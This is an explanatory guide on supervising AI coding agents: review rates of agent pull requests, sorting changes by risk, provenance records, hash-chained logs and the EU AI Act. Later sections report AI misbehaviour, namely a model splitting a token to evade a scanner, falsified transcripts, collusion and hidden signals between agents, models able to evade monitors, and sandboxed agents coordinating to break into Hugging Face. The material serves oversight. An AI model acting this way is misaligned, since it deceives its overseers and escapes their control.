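Two incidents suggest what can go wrong. In one, a designer had Codex build a scheduler for recurring tasks. Part of it ended up in the user interface code, where it didn't belong, so the team reverted the whole change. In the other, Lopopolo, who designed this way of working, lost track of an important part of the program. He was shocked to discover that a colleague had replaced its connection to outside tools while he was using it. Nothing had stopped working, but nobody had told him.

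Lopopolo says the team doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over years or where human judgement helps most. He warns others not to expect the same results without a similar investment in tools. He doesn't report how many faults reached users. His account is good evidence that a skilled team can build a useful internal product this way, but it can't show how many faults a required review would have caught.

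The team's output per engineer probably grew about fourfold, not twentyfold as his later figures imply. Tessl reports that it rose from 3.5 pull requests per engineer per week at the start of the GPT-5.2 period to 70 with GPT-5.5. In February, however, he reported 3.5 per day, or around 17 a week, which fits the totals much better. Three engineers who each merged 3.5 a week would have needed almost three years to reach 1,500, and the project was under six months old.

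Even so, 70 changes a week from each engineer is far too many to read. Five engineers working at that rate produce 70 changes every working day. Assuming a careful reading takes 20 minutes, reading them all would take more than 23 hours, which is a full day's work for three people.

### What people do in practice

Most pull requests by AI agents in popular public projects show no sign that a person examined them. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 agent pull requests from GitHub repositories that at least 100 users had starred.

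| Who left a review or comment | Pull requests | Share of all | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20,621 | 61.4% | |
| Only agents | 7,625 | 22.7% | 58.8% |
| Agents and people | 4,034 | 12.0% | 31.1% |
| Only people | 1,316 | 3.9% | 10.1% |

The paper's text gives 40.34% for reviews by both agents and people, which looks like a misprint of the count, 4,034. The paper's table gives the correct share, 31.1% of the 12,975 reviewed pull requests.

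A person visibly took part in only 15.9% of cases, but the true share of changes that somebody read must be higher, because Duma and colleagues had to treat a silent approval as no review. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), a pull request from Codex, Cursor or Claude Code also comes from the developer's own account, so the developer may have checked the code on their own computer before the pull request existed.

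This may explain a result in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026), which covers the same pull requests. Half of Codex's finished pull requests were merged or closed within about 72 seconds, and 82.6% of all its pull requests were merged. Nobody can read a substantial change that quickly, so either the developer had read it earlier or nobody read it, and the repository doesn't show which.

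People seem to give agents' code about as much attention as code written by people. In repositories with pull requests from both, Duma and colleagues found visible human participation in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which people intervened less often in agents' pull requests, so this may not hold everywhere.

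The comments themselves differed more. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with fewer than 2% on people's pull requests. A supervisor who measures review by counting human comments should exclude these commands, because someone can give them without reading the code.

When people take part, usually only one does. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) analysed 25,264 pull requests by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of them, the same developer both reviewed the agent's work and committed changes to it. (Raida's count of 19,488 is 77.1% of the full set, so the 78.9% figure may leave out some rare cases.) In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the work without changing it, and in 11.3%, two or more people took part. These figures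 are much higher than those of Duma and colleagues, partly because Raida also used records of who committed, merged or closed something, which can count a person who left no comment.

Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* also reports that projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests handled by one person and 80.3% of those handled by several. These similar rates don't show that a second person adds nothing, because people working alone mostly handled new features while groups mostly handled repairs, and the study didn't track how much of the code failed after it was merged.

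Surveys of professional developers are more reassuring. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote, so many companies evidently do both.

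Companies may well review more than public projects do. But when Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers, only 48% said they always verify AI-generated code before committing it, and people tend to overstate their own diligence.

The LeadDev answers also suggest that much of this reviewing is shallow. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones, while 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail. And 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. CodeRabbit benefits if people think human reviewers are overwhelmed, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

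### Whether a person has to understand the code

Some programmers think people should stop reading diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes. Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, says he no longer reads code. He defines the task, an agent writes the change and runs the automatic checks, and agents based on other companies' models review it. A lead agent verifies their findings, repeats the checks on the final commit, and asks him about anything that needs his judgement. He makes an exception for critical code, such as code that lives depend on.

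The best argument for this view is that reading is a weak check and gets weaker as the number of changes grows. A person skims the fortieth change of the day, but a test runs the same way every time. An hour spent writing a test also protects every later change, not only the one a reviewer could have read in that hour. Managers have always worked without reading everything, too. Lopopolo compares his role with an earlier job supporting 350 engineers, where he couldn't follow each pull request and so concentrated on giving them good systems.

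But the comparison leaves out that each of those 350 engineers presumably understood her own work and could answer questions about it. When one agent writes a change and another approves it, there may be no such person. Tests don't fully replace that person's understanding, because an agent that has misunderstood the rule on fines can easily write a test that checks for the wrong fine.

In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) argues that agents have moved the hard part of programming from writing code to deciding whether to trust it. He cites Faros AI, a company that sells analysis of developers' work. It compared teams' periods of low and high AI use. During high use, teams merged 31.3% more pull requests with no review, and incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. Osmani points out that reviews were missed because reviewers couldn't keep up, not because anyone had decided to stop reviewing.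 The comparison doesn't show that missing reviews caused the incidents, since much else changed in those teams.

This side's strongest argument is that someone must understand the code after it is merged. That person has to decide what the program should do in cases nobody foresaw, repair it when it fails, and answer to the people it harms, and can do none of this well if the code is new to them. Reviewers seem to share this concern. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about changes written by people and by AI. If some doubt remained, 19.4% would block a person's change and 43.9% would block an AI's. For AI-written changes, 55.2% would accept their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones.

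People don't always review code the way they say they would. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label made no clear difference to their decisions. They accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex, which is where careful human review should help most. Requiring a person to read every change can therefore lead reviewers to approve many changes they barely understand.

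As a middle position, a person could understand a program mostly through its approach and specification, and read individual lines only where the details are dangerous. Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, found that code takes much less effort to review when he has already chosen the approach and written a detailed specification, because he knows what the code should do before he opens it. But a mistake in the specification will look correct to the person who wrote it.

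The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Bronsdon exempts critical code, and Osmani thinks a lone developer with no users can rely mostly on tests. For everyone else, Osmani says the depth of review should depend on how much damage a fault would do, how long the code will last, and how many people need to understand it. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) examined 50 documents, mostly from vendors and programmers, about how agents are changing this work. Fourteen described reviewing according to risk, and only one proposed dropping pull requests and human review altogether.

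No measurement in those documents tested whether any of the proposals improves review. Treude and Baltes plan an experiment in which developers review agents' changes using either the diff alone or the diff plus the agent's prompt, a short summary or the full session record. Until there are such results, an operator has to decide which changes need review mainly by how much harm a mistake could do. OpenAI's policy makes sense for an internal product whose users can complain to the team directly, but it would be a poor choice for the library's program, which sends bills to the public.

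### Sorting changes by harm and reversibility

The operator can sort changes by the same two questions that help to set agents' permissions: how much harm could a mistake do, and could somebody fully undo it? For the library, the groups might look like this:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm** | A new label on a staff screen: merge after tests and agent review, then read a sample | Deleting old search statistics: a person confirms that a backup exists |
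| **Serious harm** | A new search page that could leave readers unable to find books: a person approves it, and it goes to one branch library first | The calculation of fines, or who may see a reader's loans: a person reads the change before the merge |

Git can revert any commit, but reverting a commit doesn't undo effects such as bills already sent, so git's ability to revert is little help in deciding whether a person must review a change. A leak of private data is even harder to reverse.

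Most teams can start with a short list of sensitive areas. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner that an engineer who owns the area should review changes to payments, access rights, database structure, and interfaces that several programs share. Every project should add to this list its tests and the protected files described earlier, such as CI settings and agent instructions.

Fixed rules should first assign each change to a review group, based mainly on the files it touches. The agent that wrote a change shouldn't classify it, since the misunderstanding that produced a fault could also make the change look harmless. A separate agent can look for dangers that the file names don't reveal, such as a new label that displays a reader's address, but it should be able to move a change only to a stricter group. If a pull request contains changes from several groups, the strictest group's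 rules apply to all of it, which also gives the operator a reason to ask for smaller pull requests.

A person reviewing a high-risk change needs to do more than scroll through it. She can choose two or three difficult cases and work out the right answers before looking at the agent's tests. For the fines program, she might take a book due on the Saturday before Easter, count the chargeable days on a calendar, then run the program and compare the results. This takes some time, but it checks the agent's understanding against her own, and a disagreement is informative even if the mistake is hers.

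### An accountable person and an independent approver

Every change needs one named person who answers for its effects, even if no person reads it. Teams don't agree on who that is. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automatic system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change, 14% named the person who approved it, and more than a third named neither. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of reviewers gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, about twice the share who gave that reason for human-written changes.

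The person who requested the change is usually the best person to review it, because she knows its purpose and decided to have an agent do it. Her name should be on the task before the agent starts. She needs the authority to stop the agent and revert its work, and somebody should take over when she is away. If she can't explain in a few sentences what a high-risk change does, it isn't ready to merge.

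Accountability also needs consequences. Gill says most low-risk changes at CodeRabbit ship without human review, but the company tracks the faults each engineer introduces. An engineer who ships risky changes without asking for a review has all her changes reviewed until her record improves. This seems sensible, though the company is describing its own practice, and the policy could tempt people to hide faults.

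For high-risk changes, the approver should be someone who didn't direct the author agent. If the librarian tells the agent to skip days when the library is closed, but forgets that the branch libraries close on different days, she will see that the code does what she asked and approve it. A colleague from a branch library is much more likely to notice the problem. In the pull requests that Raida studied, one developer usually handled everything, so this second view was mostly missing.

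GitHub enforces this separation for its own coding agent, but a team that sets up its own agent account must enforce it itself. GitHub normally stops authors from approving their own pull requests. But when an agent has a separate account, it counts as the author, so the developer who wrote its instructions can approve the result. The team can prevent this by recording the developer's name in the pull request and adding a required check that rejects that developer's approval.

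Reviewers can also lose their independence without breaking a rule. Two developers who approve each other's changes all day may start to trust each other instead of reading the code. The operator can rotate approvers and check whether each approval took long enough for the size of the change. A developer who works alone can wait a day and read the change again, which sometimes helps, but she should pay or persuade someone else to review code that handles money or private data.

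### Reading a sample of the rest

After sorting changes by risk, a team may still have dozens of low-risk changes a day that no person is required to read. It should read a random sample of them to check whether the tests and reviewing agents are working. Suppose 7 of the day's 70 changes are high-risk and each review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing those seven takes 2 hours 20 minutes, and reviewing a 10% sample of the other 63, about six changes, takes two more hours. The total is 4 hours 20 minutes, compared with more than 23 hours to review all 70.

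The chance that a sample contains at least one faulty change is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of changes that are faulty and n is the number in the sample. If 2% are faulty, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of containing at least one. At six changes a day, collecting that sample takes a little over eight working days.

This assumes that the reader recognises every fault she sees. If she recognises only half, the chance of finding one falls to about 40%. The operator can measure the share she recognises by adding old faulty changes to her reading list, but not to the program, and counting how many she catches. A sample with no faults also doesn't prove that the other changes are sound. Even if 5% of all changes were faulty, a sample of 50 would contain no faults about 8% of the time.

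Sampling works much worse against a single change that an attacker has planted. A 10% sample includes that change only 10% of the time, however carefully people read. Reading half of the low-risk changes would raise this to 50%, but would take more than ten hours a day. The attacker would also try to place the change in the group that gets the least attention. The limits on agents' permissions and the rules that send sensitive files to a person protect better against this than sampling does.

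A script should choose the sample at random after each change is final, so that neither the agents nor their operators know in advance what a person will read. Reviewers can read most of the sample after the merge, because this group should contain only changes that are easy to undo. A reviewer who finds a fault should look for others like it among the unread changes, then add a test that catches that kind. If the same kind of fault keeps appearing, the changes that produce it belong in a stricter group.

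The operator should check the sample against the faults that users report. If most of those faults come from changes that no person read, she has sorted the changes badly or is sampling too few of them. To make this comparison, she has to count the faults that reach users. Only 22% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations do this.

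## Recording who did what and why

When a user reports a fault, the operator has to find the change that caused it and then work out why the agent made that change. Git's `blame` command helps with the first part by listing the commit that last touched each line. For the second part, the operator needs records that git doesn't keep, and has to arrange them before the agents start because an agent won't remember its previous session.

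### What git history proves

Git doesn't check the author's name on a commit, so anyone, including an agent, can commit in the name of the library's manager with one line:

```
git -c user.name="Ruth Adeyemi" -c user.email="ruth@library.example" commit -m "Fix fines"
```

The date is just as easy to set. The hosting platform can identify the account that pushed the commit, because that account had to log in, but it stores this in its own records, not in the commit.

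A signed commit is better evidence. The signer's software calculates a signature from the commit's contents and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that somebody or something with access to the private key signed exactly those contents, but it doesn't prove who wrote the lines or that anyone read them. If a developer's computer signs commits automatically and her agent runs on it, the agent's commits carry her valid signature.

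An operator should give each agent its own key. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, commits from Copilot's cloud agent name Copilot as the author, are signed, and appear as "Verified". This label is good evidence that the commit came from GitHub's service, but it doesn't show that the code is correct.

Some routine operations also remove steps from the history. Squashing combines all the commits on a branch into one new commit when the branch merges. If an agent made six signed commits, including a failed attempt and its reversal, the main branch gets one commit with the final code and none of the six signatures. The pull request's page usually still lists the six commits, but a copy of the repository doesn't include that page. A force push can drop commits even before anyone opens a pull request.

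Some work never produces a commit, as when an agent reads code for an hour and gives up, or finds that another agent already holds the task it wants. Sarkar points out that when two agents race to close a task, only the winner leaves a trace in the pull requests, which is why his tool grite logs agents' claims on tasks. Git also omits refused actions, which matter even more to a supervisor. An agent that tries five times to open a password file, is refused each time, and then delivers a clean fix leaves the same git history as an agent that only delivers the fix.

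### A record for each change

A provenance record is evidence of which agent, model, task and person a change came from. The table below is a completed record for an invented repair at the library, made after a reminder letter gave the amount due as £60.00 instead of £0.60.

| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Task and requester | Issue 240, "Letters ask for 100 times the fine"; Ruth Adeyemi, 17 November, 09:01 | The platform's login |
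| Agent and model | `fines-writer`; exact model version; AGENTS.md as it stood at commit `4be107a` | The program that started the agent |
| Parent agent | `task-manager`, session 0417 | The same program |
| Session | 0418, from 09:02 to 09:14 | The same program |
| Tool calls | 31, including a search for every use of `fine(`, an edit to `letters.py`, three test runs, and one refused request to an outside website | The program that runs the tools |
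| Messages read | Issue 240 and its two comments; the commit message about the switch to pence | The program that runs the tools |
| Messages sent | One comment on issue 240; one pull request | The platform |
| Tests | `letter(3)` asks for £0.60: passed on the merged code. Not tested: printing | CI; the agent lists what it left out |
| Approvals | `fines-reviewer`, commit `c20f9d1`, 09:21; Tom Hale, same commit, 11:40 | The platform |
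| Resulting commit | `e8835b2`, made by squashing three commits | Git |
| Stated reason | "The function returns pence, but the letter treats the result as pounds" | The agent |

The agent writes the stated reason and the list of untested parts, and software that the agent doesn't control supplies everything else. The record should keep the agent's entries visibly separate from the software's, because a supervisor can rely on the software's entries much more.

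The parent field lets her follow a chain of agents back to a person. If `task-manager` started `fines-writer`, and a scheduled job started `task-manager`, the chain should end with the person who set up the schedule. A chain that ends at a program is a warning sign, because it may mean that nobody asked for the work.

Recording the model version and instruction file for each change helps the operator trace faults. Two runs of `fines-writer` a month apart may have used different models and different instructions. If one model version turns out to mishandle dates, the operator can list every change it made.

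The field that lists the messages an agent read is the one people are most likely to leave out, and the most useful one after an attack. If the operator discovers that a comment on issue 198 contained a prompt injection, she can search for every session that read the comment, then for every session that read something those sessions wrote. Without this field, she would have to suspect every change made since the comment appeared.

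An approval should name the exact commit that the approver saw, because the agent may have added another afterwards. The record should also include gaps in testing. *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, requires an AI assistant that couldn't build or test a fix to say so explicitly, because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

### Attaching the record to a commit

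The simplest method is a trailer, a line at the end of a commit message that gives a name and a value. One example is Claude Code's co-author line. This line can also appear in the text of a pull request, which is where Selvanayagam and Ghaleb searched for it. Every copy of the repository includes its trailers, but whoever writes a commit can change or omit them, so a trailer is only a declaration, like the author's name. Squashing a branch removes its trailers unless the new commit message includes them.

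Since March 2026, Copilot's cloud agent has added a trailer called `Agent-Logs-Url` to each commit, linking it to the full log of the session that produced it. The log contains the agent's reasoning and the tools it used, which is far more than a commit message could hold. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), the commit also lists the person who assigned the task as co-author. GitHub still described the same arrangement in November.

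Two changes made with GitHub Copilot in the same repository may leave very different evidence, depending on where Copilot ran. Users can archive a session from the cloud agent but can't delete it, and anyone with access to the repository can see it. Sessions on a developer's own computer are not shared by default, and the developer can delete them.

Large companies can collect both kinds. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) introduced a feature that sends prompts, responses and tool calls from the cloud agent, the command-line program and the main editors to a storage system the customer chooses. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, which still listed the feature as a preview in August, describes it as limited to certain enterprise customers. The document also explains that GitHub cuts off any request or response that won't fit in a one-megabyte record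 and marks it `truncated`. A long test log could easily be cut, so the operator should search for that mark.

Agent Trace, a format Cursor proposed in January 2026, is meant to work across products. A trace record lists ranges of lines and labels each one as human, AI, mixed or unknown, with optional fields for the model and a link to the conversation. To look up a line, a developer runs git's `blame` command to find the commit that last changed it, opens the trace for that commit and file, and finds the range that contains the line. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the format's supporters. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), an entry in the consultancy's technology review, rated the format "Assess" in April and reported early interest from teams.

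Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) isn't ready to serve as an operator's only record. In November the proposal was still a request for comments at version 0.1.0. It leaves open how to store traces and handle merges, so a squash can leave a trace pointing at a commit that is no longer on the main branch. A valid record can omit the model, the conversation and the commit. The format has no dedicated fields for the requester, tests or approvals, although a product can put them in a free-form section. The formal definition accepts only two-part version numbers such as 1.0, so a strict checker would reject the proposal's own examples, which use 0.1.0.

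*draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) combines line attribution with a record of the session's messages, tool calls, reasoning and events. This is closer to the record described above, but it too is a draft.

The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the Linux operating system, asks for much less. Contributors who used an AI tool add an `Assisted-by` line to their patch (a change proposed by e-mail). The line used to name the product and model, as in `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus`. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed replacing this with `Assisted-by: LLM`, arguing that the names were free advertising and added little useful information.

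Another developer, Jeff Layton, wanted to drop the requirement altogether because not everyone followed it and its purpose was unclear. The maintainer Greg KH (2026), in *Re: [PATCH] Documentation*, replied that he didn't care what the line said but needed it to decide how to review a patch. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, recirculated Brauner's change, asked whether there was a consensus, and noted that at least one maintainer removed the lines before accepting patches. By August the new wording was in linux-next, where developers collect changes for coming releases.

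A yes-or-no line is enough for Greg KH's purpose, but an operator who has to trace a fault to a model version needs more. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested in the same discussion that the line could list what the model was used for, such as design, code or tests. Under the kernel's rules, an agent must not add the `Signed-off-by` line, because only a person can legally certify that the project may use the code. The person who submits the patch has to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

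| What a supervisor wants to know | Copilot's cloud agent | Agent Trace | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for or submitted the change | Co-author line | No field | `Signed-off-by` line |
| Which lines came from an agent | The whole commit, unless somebody edits it later | Line by line | No |
| Which tools the agent used | Session log | Only through a linked conversation | Specialised analysis tools, optionally |
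| Who reviewed it | The pull request's page | No field | `Reviewed-by` lines |

An operator who wants a fuller record can keep it outside the repository and put only its number in the commit message, for example `Agent-Record: 0418`. Because the number has to exist before the commit, the software that runs the agent can assign it at the start of the session and add the commit's identifier to the record afterwards. A required check can reject any agent's pull request that has no matching record.

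### Making later edits visible

Whoever controls a log can usually edit it. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length. If one letter of the text changes, the value changes completely, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same value. In a chain, each hash covers the new event and the previous hash:

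h(i) = H(h(i−1), event i)

H is the hash function and h(0) is an agreed starting value. The table below shows a chain of three events, then the same chain after somebody altered the second event and recalculated the hashes. The values are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| i | Original event | h(i) | Event after the edit | New h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, agent claims issue 240 | `7c1e` | Unchanged | `7c1e` |
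| 2 | 09:06, tests run, one fails | `b904` | 09:06, tests run, all pass | `e25d` |
| 3 | 09:14, agent opens pull request | `3fa8` | Unchanged | `90b6` |

The third event is the same in both versions, but its hash differs because it depends on the second one. If the forger had changed the event and left the old hashes alone, anyone who recalculated the chain would notice. But this forger recalculated the hashes too, so the new chain is consistent and looks genuine by itself. Only someone who kept the original `3fa8` elsewhere can tell that the chain has changed. That copy would also expose a forger who deleted the third event.

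The software therefore has to send the latest hash out of the system regularly. If it sends the hash to an outside mailbox every hour and somebody alters the log at 10:40, the 10:00 hash protects the entries made up to 10:00, but not those made in the forty minutes since. The chain can't restore the original text, so the operator also needs a backup.

Checking the chain can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. If the agent's software had written "all pass" at 09:06 although one test had failed, the chain would preserve the false result. The chain also can't reveal an action that nobody logged.

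Git also links its records in a chain of hashes. A commit's identifier is a hash that covers the files, the message and the identifiers of the commits before it. Someone who wrote down yesterday's latest identifier can therefore tell whether a force push has since rewritten the history up to that point. As with other hash chains, this can reveal later changes to an author name but not whether the name was true to begin with.

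### Where to write the log

A chain can't correct false entries, so which program writes them matters more than the chain's mathematics. An agent that can write to its own log might alter it because of an injected instruction, or by accident while deleting old files.

When a language model requests a command, a separate program runs it and returns the output. That program should keep the log. It should record the request before running the command and the result afterward, so that a crash can't leave an action without an entry. If it can't reach the log, it should refuse to do anything except read files. It should also log the requests it refuses, since these leave no commit.

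This program and the log both have to be out of the agent's reach. The program should run outside the agent's sandbox, under an account that can only append to the log. Otherwise an agent could alter the results before they are logged, a risk illustrated by the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face incident. The person who runs the agents also shouldn't have sole control over deleting the log. In a small team, that person can send the daily hash to a colleague.

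Logging commands misses what happens inside them. An agent may write a script and run it with `python tidy.py`. The log will contain one short command, but the script may have edited forty files and contacted a website. The sandbox should also record which files changed during each command, and the firewall should record each connection. For code that an agent produces through a script, Cursor suggests comparing the files before and after the script runs.

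A supervisor can use such a log to check an agent's summary. If the agent reports that all tests passed, the log should show a test run after its last edit, with the result. If it doesn't, the agent either didn't run the tests or ran them before it finished editing.

### How far to trust an agent's stated reasoning

Many session logs include a chain of thought, the text that a model generates while working towards an answer. This text can reveal a purpose that the actions alone would not. When OpenAI's model split a login token in two, as described earlier, its reasoning showed that it meant to get around a scanner. Someone who saw only the commands might have thought this was an odd way to store a token.

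This text has become less dependable in at least one leading model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged in the model card a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions.

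OpenAI bases this largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, and it found Astra less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The decrease is therefore not a sign that Astra behaves worse, but a supervisor who finds nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning has learned less than she would have from Sol's.

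Later models may be even harder to follow. OpenAI's Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next piece of text, so it can do more of the work without writing anything down. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were alarmed mainly because other companies might copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

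An operator can't settle that question, but she can avoid depending on the answer by basing the record on tool calls. That record stays useful if she switches to a model with less readable reasoning. She should use the agent's reasoning to decide where to look, then check that reasoning against what the agent did.

Some of the reasons agents give are easy to check. syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026), a public log from an automatic tester for the Linux kernel, records an agent's decision about whether Brauner's patch was worth fuzzing, which means feeding a program unusual inputs to make it fail. The agent, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided it was not, because the patch changed only documentation. The log contains the patch, the model, the time and the instruction, so anyone can confirm the reason in a few seconds. A claim such as "I checked every place that uses this function" is harder to confirm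 from the patch, but the tool calls will show whether the agent searched for the function at all.

### Secrets, privacy and access

A complete log can itself do harm, because it may contain passwords that a command printed or personal data from a test. In the library's case, the output of a failed test might include a borrower's name and loans. Visual Studio Code's *Save, sync, and query session history* explains that the editor removes secrets it recognises before copying a session to GitHub, but warns users not to rely on this to catch every one.

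The best protection is to keep real data and long-lived credentials out of the agent's environment, so that they can't reach the log. If a password ends up there anyway, the operator should revoke it at once. Removing it from the log isn't enough, because someone may already have copied it, and GitHub doesn't let users delete its cloud agent's sessions.

Deletion also conflicts with tamper-evidence. A borrower may have a legal right to have her data erased, but removing an event would break the hash chain. The operator can avoid this by storing each message separately and putting only its hash in the chain, which still works after the message is deleted. The operator should also add a long random number to each message before hashing it, and delete that number with the message. Otherwise someone could guess a short text, such as a name, and check the guess by comparing its hash with the one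 in the chain.

Teams usually have enough storage to keep their logs. Assuming each log takes five megabytes, a team that runs 70 sessions a day would collect about 88 gigabytes in a year of 250 working days, which an ordinary laptop could hold. The operator can keep the short records for as long as the code is in use and delete the full transcripts sooner, since those contain most of the sensitive text.

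Developers may need to read the logs to understand a change, security staff to investigate incidents, and the person responsible for a change to check it, but none of them needs to see everything. In a public project, the operator should find out what outsiders can see before anyone includes a customer's name in a prompt. She should also tell her staff what the logs contain, because logged prompts partly record how people work.

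Agents that search the logs need limits too. A session log contains the text of every issue and web page the logged agent read, so a prompt injection in one of them remains in the log. An agent that summarises logs should have only read-only tools and see only the logs that the person asking is allowed to read.

The operator can test the records in a few minutes each week. She picks a merged commit at random and checks whether the records show who asked for it, which agent and model wrote it, what the agent read, which tests ran and who approved the final version. If any of this is missing, she would also lack it when investigating a serious fault. Other signs of trouble are agent commits with no record, gaps in the numbering of events, and sessions that changed files but show no tool calls.

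### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and oversight for high-risk AI systems. It distinguishes between providers, who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, the organisations that use it.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation |
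| 14 | Provider, through the system's design and the measures it specifies for deployers | Let people oversee the system effectively: understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months unless other law provides otherwise |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority; monitor the system; keep the logs under its control for at least six months, with the same exception |

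These duties don't apply to an agent just because it writes code. A system is high-risk if it is used for a listed purpose or forms part of certain regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of listed fields. Writing software isn't a listed field, so the agents that maintain the library's program are outside these rules.

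The rules can still affect a team that uses coding agents. If its agents write a program that uses AI to rank job applicants, that program is probably high-risk, and its provider must build in the logging that Article 12 requires. That log would cover the program's decisions about applicants, not the sessions in which agents wrote the code. An AI system that an employer used to judge its developers' performance from their session logs could also be high-risk, because monitoring and evaluating workers is one of the listed purposes.

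The high-risk duties haven't taken effect yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for systems with a listed purpose now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems in regulated products, which the National Law Review says include medical devices and machinery, they begin on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

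An operator outside these rules could still keep her own agents' logs for at least six months. She would have to export them from GitHub, because the audit log there goes back only 180 days, a few days short of six months. An enterprise that doesn't stream its session data can download only the last 48 hours of it.

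## Detecting and stopping coordination that nobody approved

A supervisor who reads each agent's records separately can miss what several agents are doing together. Each session may look like ordinary work, or at worst a minor breach, while the group pursues something nobody asked for.

Unapproved coordination means that agents exchange information or divide work through a channel their operators didn't set up or permit. It differs from error, permitted teamwork and collusion:

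| | Example from the library | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Two agents both fix issue 212 because neither read the task list | They exchanged nothing |
| Permitted teamwork | The reviewing agent asks for a correction on the pull request's page | The operator approved both the channel and the task |
| Unapproved coordination | Two writing agents leave each other notes in a folder meant for temporary test files | Nobody approved the channel, though the notes may be harmless |
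| Collusion | The reviewing agent approves whatever the writing agent sends, so that both finish sooner | The agents jointly serve an end against their operator's interest |

A supervisor can't read a channel she doesn't know about. Two agents that use one to swap notes about a slow test may save time, but the same channel can just as easily carry a prompt injection or a stolen password. Agents can also collude without a secret channel, by favouring each other in ordinary review comments.

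Agents could also hide messages inside approved text, for example by using a comma in a certain place to mean "approve this". Reading the comments would rarely expose such a signal, so the operator does better to check results, such as whether the approved code works. She should look for open messages first, because in the best-documented case the agents wrote to each other in clumsy but mostly readable English.

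### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart organised themselves on a message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On the same day, researchers from METR, which tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published an independent account based on six days at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

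OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

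Some of the tasks were impossible because the given flaw could never yield the flag. The test's creators estimate this is true of 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI found that no model had solved any of 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

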